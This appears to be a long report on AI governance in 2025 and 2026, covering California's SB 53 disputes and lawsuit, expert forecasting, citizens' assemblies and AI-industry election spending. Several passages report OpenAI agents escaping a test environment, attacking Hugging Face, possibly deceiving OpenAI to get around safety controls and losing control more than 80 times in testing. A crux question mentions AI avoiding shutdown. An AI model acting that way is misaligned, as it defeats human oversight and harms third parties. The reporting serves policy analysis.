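The first allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

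OpenAI answered that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best score on a benchmark of autonomous work. Calvin said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

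OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model whose compliance depended on it. Johnston called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The attorney general could investigate under the statute, but his office would not say whether it was.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments for them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised to publish these assessments for its new models, including assessments of the danger that it might lose control of the models. This allegation would be easier to settle than the first, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published. The Midas Project, which made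 both allegations, is one of the small groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, so the public part of SB 53's enforcement has depended heavily on such groups.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a larger gap in SB 53. According to National Law Review's summary, the law's critical incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. The attack might still count as one if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its safety controls. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

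Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule could protect OpenAI by raising its competitors' costs, but might also be necessary. The $500 million threshold would currently shield small companies from most of those costs, so his first point depends on California later lowering it. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was already paying for this monitoring after the attack and wanted its rivals to pay too.

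Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the company on November 16, although he had a financial reason to hesitate. AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

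California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts and other mostly public material. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

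Bonta sued under California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. One of his main claims is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. If he wins on this point, companies could face penalties for misleading public statements about safety, even statements that no AI law requires. Companies might then describe their precautions more accurately or disclose fewer of them.

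The fines may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though it could count many more, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the conduct. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that a judge could order better monitoring and that the case could force OpenAI to produce a fuller account of what happened. If the case settles before trial, OpenAI might not have to produce that account.

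By early December 2026 no court had ruled on Bonta's claims, and he had announced no penalty under SB 53.

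## Tests of structured debate and public deliberation, 2022 to 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Sam Altman asked what would happen when it ended. The institute's statement on superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban with no set end date. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Lifting the ban would require establishing what scientists think and what the public wants. Since 2022, researchers, companies and governments have tried several methods that might help with this, though mostly for other purposes.

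*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the first to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. Worry about superintelligence crosses party lines, but the count is weak evidence of how many people disagreed, because they had nothing to sign.

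The signatories also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The definition also varies, from AI that beats all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, as thezvi quotes the statement, to "most" in Hardin's press release, which is a much lower bar. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any version precise enough to serve as policy "would not feel nice to sign". He seems to be right, since Russell and the Asia Times writer might each have refused to sign the other's version.

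### What experts predict

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to get experts to agree about threats to humanity through a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 89 experts, many of them specialists in a particular threat such as AI or nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They first forecast alone and then argued in teams, with prizes for accuracy.

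According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates. The two groups still disagreed about most of the risks. In the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent dozens of hours reading and answering one another's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal article on the study, and its subtitle refers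 to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", meaning research that opponents carry out together.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

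The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlights this as one of the study's surprises. A sceptic who expects serious trouble only after this century could reasonably support a ban on superintelligence until the science improves.

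Events have since overtaken some of the forecasts made alongside these estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups expected it too late, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to give less weight to the sceptics' views on the speed of AI progress. But someone can misjudge progress in mathematics and still be right that extinction is very unlikely. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile, because the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 did some of the things described in the crux about shutdown.

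Newer panels could track such changes. In 2025 the institute began repeated surveys of several hundred AI experts, economists and policy specialists. The United Nations created an International Scientific Panel on AI the same year and chose its members in February 2026. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, separates what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and says experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Another member, Joëlle Barral, warned against "investing in fear". Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, so a panel like this would need a conflict-of-interest rule before it could certify a consensus on whether to lift a ban.

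A certifying panel would also need to quantify the risk. The worried group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics', but even the sceptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times the ceiling of one in 10 million that Price borrowed from commercial aviation. If that ceiling is anywhere near right, even the sceptics' forecast would justify a ban. Experts who agree on the probability could still disagree about policy because they accept different amounts of risk.

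### Facts and worldviews

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over AI's future come mostly from philosophical views about history and technology, and much less from technical facts. They leave aside whether advanced AI would be good or bad and ask why people disagree about whether it will transform society at all. They divide people into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", who part over three questions:

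1. Can intelligence exist without biology?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Does technology keep accelerating over the long run, or does it level off?

Within the first camp, "strong" transformationalists think the change is inevitable and "weak" ones think it likely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, accepts that each technology eventually slows down but argues that one that improves faster always replaces it, so overall progress stays exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs to the weak group because he expects the change provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

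Fisher and Severini's best example of the danger in such arguments is a prediction by the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s, he extrapolated from the doubling of coal output that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The forecasting study gives their argument some support. If the two groups had mainly disagreed about facts, dozens of hours of shared reading should have moved them more, and the answer to the best question about the next few years should have closed more than a twentieth of the gap. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to different worldviews. Hinton has similarly attributed his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed".

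But the two groups' philosophies did not seem incompatible when they considered the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about what would happen by 2100, which events will slowly settle. Evidence also gradually narrows some of Fisher and Severini's three questions. The seemingly philosophical question of whether a machine can be intelligent matters less for forecasting now than it did in 2005, because machines now do much of what people then offered as examples of intelligence. People have also made many checkable forecasts about whether progress will level off.

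So the claim looks about half right. If "scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement means agreement on whether superintelligence will go well, debate may never produce it. A panel is more likely to agree on a narrower question, such as whether a particular developer's evidence shows that it can control a particular system. Russell reads the statement in much this narrower sense.

### Votes at public debates

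Thousands of people have watched debates about whether AI is an existential threat. The best-known was the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses such a threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

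Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

A three-point swing is also hard to interpret. It could mean that only 3% of the audience changed their minds, or that 20% moved one way and 17% the other. The audience had bought tickets to a debate about AI, so they don't represent Toronto or the wider public. The motion that AI poses an existential threat was also vague enough that someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% could both honestly vote for it.

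This kind of vote shows which arguments persuade an interested audience in one evening. Organisers could make it more useful by asking for a probability instead of yes or no, matching each person's answers from before and after the debate, and asking again a month later.

Organisers could also use a narrower motion, such as whether a government could enforce a pause on AI training without mass surveillance, the question that divided Dan Hendrycks and Max Hodak. An audience's considered view on that would be more useful to a legislator than another vote on whether AI is dangerous.

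### What polls can measure

Polls include people who would not buy a ticket to a debate. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control.

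Other pollsters got similar answers about speed. In a February survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In May, the figure was 71% in a survey by YouGov (2026). These findings are about as solid as polling gets, but they measure a mood and don't show how much slower people would like AI to develop, or what they would give up to slow it down.

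The details vary more between polls. Pew recorded "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Only 19% said the pace of AI development was about right, compared with 27% in AP-NORC's poll, so some of the apparent satisfaction may come from people without a firm view. Party differences vary too. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 66% in a YouGov poll a few months earlier.

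Poll results on AI competition with China depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that made voters choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults that did not force that choice. Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. The US can do both only if China slows down too, and a poll gives respondents no chance to work through that problem and answer again.

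Polls are least clear about who should decide how advanced AI develops. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to decide, with technology companies fourth. Voters in the Fox poll split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). The industry most likely ranked higher in the Fox poll because Fox did not offer scientists as an answer. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) similarly finds that most people want action but few agree on who should take it.

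Campaigners have another reason to choose their wording carefully. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", basing this on the 5% in the Future of Life Institute's poll who supported the status quo of unregulated development. His figure counts everyone who did not support the status quo as an opponent of the race. A fairer figure is the 64% who opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is still a large majority. The institute's later survey, *New Poll* (2026), asked 1,004 likely voters to weigh pairs of opposing statements, but the institute wrote both statements in each pair.

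Frazier (2026) concludes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling can give only broad indications of what the public would accept. A majority in a poll is evidence of "public buy-in", but it might disappear or grow after people spent a few hours hearing about the downsides of a ban.

### Exercises in deliberation

Deliberation is supposed to measure what people think after those few hours. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. Companies and governments have run several exercises on AI with at least some of these features. The table also includes an Irish assembly on abortion because it had a clear effect.

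| Exercise | Participants | Procedure | Where the result went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Small-group discussion online | To Meta |
| Meta forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Small-group discussion online | To Meta |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Writing and voting on principles online | Into an experimental model |
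| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Three weekends of hearings and discussion | To the government, as advice |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 people chosen by lot | Five weekends of hearings and discussion | To parliament, then a referendum |

Meta ran its forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses the Deliberative Polling method. Participants read briefing papers, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts, and answer the same questionnaire before and after. Researchers compare them with similar people who did not take part, to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the week's news.

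By the end of Meta's 2023 forum, majorities of participants were willing to let chatbots use their past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a further forum in 2024 again had more than 1,000 participants. She regards the forums as proof that deliberation works at a large scale. They do show that thousands of people in different countries can discuss a technical subject online. Their effect on Meta's products is much less clear, because Meta had not committed to following the results.

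Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had a more visible effect. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a "constitution", a written statement of how it should behave, and the organisers wanted to know what the public would put in one. Participants used an online tool called Polis to write 1,127 short principles and cast 38,252 votes on other people's. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

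Anthropic then trained one experimental model on each text. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability from this research to Claude's constitution. But in January 2026 it replaced the whole document with one written by a small internal team, with some outside experts and input from Claude. The public was not involved, as Landemore complains.

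Polis users cannot reply to one another, so the 1,000 Americans voted without debating, and the exercise can't show whether debate would have changed their minds. Anthropic's later survey, in which an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week, was not a deliberation either. It reached 159 countries, but only people who already used Claude, so it is a poor guide to whether the public wants the product.

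The Belgian panel is closer to a real citizens' assembly, but it met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, Europe's main law on AI. It met between February and April 2024, months after negotiators had settled the Act's contents. Its members could still advise on later policy.

Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with online platforms. Their recommendations included a regulator for digital services and an ombudsperson for users, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the government introduced a bill that would have created similar bodies, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The assemblies may have helped get these bodies into the bill, though campaigners and officials were also pressing for something similar.

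Ireland's assembly is an example of one with a firm link to a decision. On early pregnancy, 64% of its votes were for allowing abortion for any reason. The government then put the constitutional ban to a referendum in May 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove it. The questions differed, so the near match is partly luck, but it suggests that 99 people chosen by lot can reach a view close to the one the country reaches after a long public argument. Abortion was a familiar subject on which most people already had views, and nobody knows whether a sample would predict the public's final view on superintelligence equally well.

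None of the AI exercises asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. They therefore offer no direct evidence about the statement's second condition.

### A global assembly and the stag hunt

Landemore has argued for years that the public should be consulted. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the case for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. In August 2026 Landemore proposed consulting the public in three tiers, each slower than the last: an online consultation of hundreds of millions of people through the AI companies' own chatbots, then live online deliberation, then national assemblies that lead up to a global one. The proposal includes the faster online consultation because AI might develop before the slower tiers finish.

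*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, applies the idea to company leaders' calls that September for a slower pace. The leaders say they want to slow down but can't do it alone. Companies fear their rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. The two races are connected because American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

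Many people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but it escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts the others will stay.

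With invented numbers, one company's payoffs might look like this:

| The company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the company is sure that its rival will slow down, it should slow down too, since 4 is more than 3. If it is sure that the rival will race, it should race, since 2 is more than 0. In between, let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The company should slow down only if

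4*p* > 2 + *p*,

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. A company that would love a joint slowdown, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that its rival feels the same way, should still race.

A coordinated slowdown gets harder with more companies. If one defector is enough to ruin the slowdown, and a company is 90% sure that each of five rivals will cooperate, independently of the others, the company can be only 59% sure that all five will, which is below the threshold.

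This is why Landemore and Tang say the way out is assurance rather than coercion, and think assurance requires verification. Inspections can make each company more confident that the others will keep to the agreement, and can reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the honest company to start racing again, so that its payoff is 1 instead of 0, that company needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will keep to the agreement.

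Inspections work this way only if the rival believes the inspector. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems, but the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang doubt that such evaluators could reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Agreement therefore also needs a witness whom all sides trust. For this role, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

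The argument depends on one number in the table, the value of racing against a rival that has slowed down. If that value is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The company should then race even if it trusts its rival completely, and only penalties will stop it. Landemore and Tang assume that nobody really prefers a lead to a shared slowdown, because the lead is temporary and "might ruin everyone". A company that expects to earn trillions of dollars from being first might disagree.

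Han and colleagues' model of an AI race suggests when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. At the 60% chance of disaster used earlier, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes a stag hunt only above about two-thirds. Few people who run AI companies would put the risk nearly so high. But the model leaves out harm to anyone else, and for someone who also counts the deaths of everyone they know as a loss, the race becomes a stag hunt at a much lower risk. Amodei and Altman may be in a stag hunt if they mean what they say about extinction, while some of their investors are in a prisoner's dilemma.

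It is also unclear whether an assembly could be the witness. Its independence from governments would make it more trustworthy, but only governments can order Chinese and American data centres to admit inspectors. And 100 people chosen by lot can't tell whether a training run has exceeded a limit, so they would depend on technical staff, and each side would ask who had hired the staff. An assembly seems better suited to setting the limit, or to questioning inspectors in public, than to checking compliance itself.

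### Objections to assemblies

The company exercises were biased because both companies had already decided to build chatbots. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, and Anthropic asked which principles to train into one. In Landemore's quick tier, people would at least say what they never want AI to do, but the tier would run on the companies' chatbots, which would also summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this problem and cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries, in which the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. The later tiers are partly meant to correct this. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

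Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving the public more power through a council of 100 Americans chosen by lot. The council would train for three months and then select three constitutions for AI models from proposals by companies, researchers and anyone who could collect 100,000 signatures. Only models that followed one of the three could win federal contracts. Unlike Meta's forums, this would have a real consequence for companies, but the public still could not decide that a model should not exist.

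Lay panels can have a broader brief than this. The Cambridge review board of 1976 considered whether Harvard's DNA research should go ahead at all. Its members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, according to the Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), and they could have recommended against the research. The difference was that the board was convened by the city, which had power over the laboratory, rather than by the laboratory itself.

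That board took months, and a frontier model can be out of date in less time. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies leave emergencies to officials, meeting beforehand to set the bounds within which officials may act quickly and afterwards to judge whether they stayed within them. This works for questions that change slowly, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable or who may authorise a shutdown. It works less well for a threshold measured in computing power, which might need revision every year. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* goes further and treats the delay as potentially useful, since it might slow decisions just enough for safety to be taken into account. This argument does not address the concern that delay lets China win.

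The worry that organisers steer the result is harder to answer. They choose the experts, write the briefing papers and decide which options go to a vote, and each choice can affect the outcome. Putting opponents on an advisory board and publishing the materials both help. A stronger check would be for two organisers with opposite views to run separate assemblies on the same question. It would be hard to blame the organisers for conclusions that both groups reached, and any differences would show how much the choice of organiser matters. A second assembly would double the cost, but the total would still be small compared with what companies spend on a single frontier model.

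A well-run assembly can also fail to change policy. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-citizen climate convention "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that a permanent global assembly is being set up, but that its initial subject is climate. A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make deliberation by ordinary people part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still designing its model for local assemblies.

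## Election spending, lobbying and advocacy campaigns, 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and allied nonprofits ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these donors opposed new AI rules and others supported them.

### The crypto model

Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. An appeals court then removed the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits that give to them usually don't have to name theirs, so donors can stay anonymous by giving through a nonprofit.

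In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes this as making an example of him and says many people credit Fairshake with the most pro-crypto Congress ever. The money may not have decided the race, since Donald Trump won Ohio easily on the same day, but other legislators could not be sure of that, so the threat worked either way. Brown won a Senate seat again in November 2026, a year in which Fairshake spent $166 million.

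Leading the Future, the super PAC that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman founded in August 2025, copied this model and hired some of the same people. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm with close ties to the crypto campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The main committee funds two others that buy the advertisements, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy.

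### The groups and their money

Press reports often mix up what these groups were promised, what they received and what they spent.

| Network | Promised or sought | Raised | Spent on the midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | $76 million in its main committee by October 14, 2026 | At least $54 million |
| Public First | $50 million | $80 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
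| Meta's state committees | $65 million | Outside the federal totals | Outside the federal totals |

Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that its network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee's filings show about half that amount. The rest may be unpaid pledges or gifts to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, the main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, including $47 million to other committees. Adding its spending to theirs would count that $47 million twice.

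Four people gave almost all of the $50.3 million in the main committee's filing for 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said the next month that he would not donate again.

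Public First supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Together, these gifts were half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

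Anthropic restricted its $40 million gift to Public First to policy education, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Even a restricted gift frees other donors' money for campaigning. Public First says it put $63 million into the midterms, but its other donors gave only $40 million. If Anthropic's money could not pay for election advertising, either the group raised more later or its total includes advertising that counts as education.

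Meta concentrated its election spending on the states. It has one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. Financial Express quotes a Meta executive who complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Google and Meta also back a separate committee for California's legislative elections, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. A state legislative race costs far less than a Senate race, so this money may have more effect than the same amount spent on Congress. Most laws on frontier models so far have also come from the states.

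### The New York 12th district primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was for a safe Democratic House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a computer scientist and state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the primary in October 2025. He campaigned for independent safety tests of frontier models and for contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April 2026 he proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier developers to compensate people who lose their jobs.

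Leading the Future began advertising against Bores within weeks. One early advertisement discussed AI policy, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration agency ICE uses for deportations, and for taking donations from Palantir employees. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* reports that current and former Palantir employees called the advertisement about ICE highly deceptive, because Palantir was much less involved in the agency's operations when Bores worked there. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among Leading the Future's backers.

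Shortly before the vote, WUWM reported more than $15 million in AI-linked spending on the race. Much of the money for Bores arrived late, and the final total was more than $27 million.

| Source of the money | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy, part of Public First | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
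| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people with ties to AI safety groups | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

On June 23 Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed Lasher, and Bloomberg alone spent more to help him than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

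The result is poor evidence that money decides elections, because the AI groups that wanted Bores to win outspent those that wanted him to lose by more than two to one. It is unclear whether the attacks hurt him. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31% chance on the day before the vote. He might have done better without the attacks, but they brought him national coverage and more donations. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

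Lasher's victory did not give the industry an ally. He supports a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" involved. Leading the Future may have had more effect outside the district. Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act shortly after the advertisements began, and she insisted on one in December 2025. But trade groups had been lobbying her for months, so the timing doesn't show that the advertisements influenced her.

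### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in the November elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 had won and two races were still uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law.

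Leading the Future's record of 41 wins among 48 candidates, or 85%, is weak evidence about the effect of its money. If each candidate had an 85% chance of winning without the group's help, about 41 would be expected to win even if its advertisements changed no votes. Something like this probably happened, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. A fairer test would compare each result with the candidate's odds just before the group spent money on the race. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, so by that standard it did badly in those races.

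Its most surprising loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million there supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who got 46.5% of the vote. Republicans lost in many places that year, so her defeat does not prove that the industry's support hurt her. The same national swing makes Public First's results hard to interpret, because several Republicans it supported also lost.

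Both networks mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. Spending early makes sense because few people vote in primaries and many districts are safe for one party. The November results therefore mostly reflect voters' party preferences in seats where the AI groups had already chosen whom to support.

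Winning candidates may also disagree with the groups that funded their advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and has come out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal "guardrails". These politicians will probably still give donors access, which is most useful to a group that wants to stop a bill. A federal bill must pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, and opponents need to block it at only one of these stages.

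Deterrence is even harder to measure, because it would mainly affect legislators who never propose a bill for fear of an expensive primary, and they can't be identified from election results. Public opinion gives them a reason to fear voters instead. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In other exit polling, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. The 56% figure may be too high, because voters asked directly about an issue tend to say it matters, and few voters in earlier polls ranked AI among their top concerns.

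### Advertisements that leave out AI

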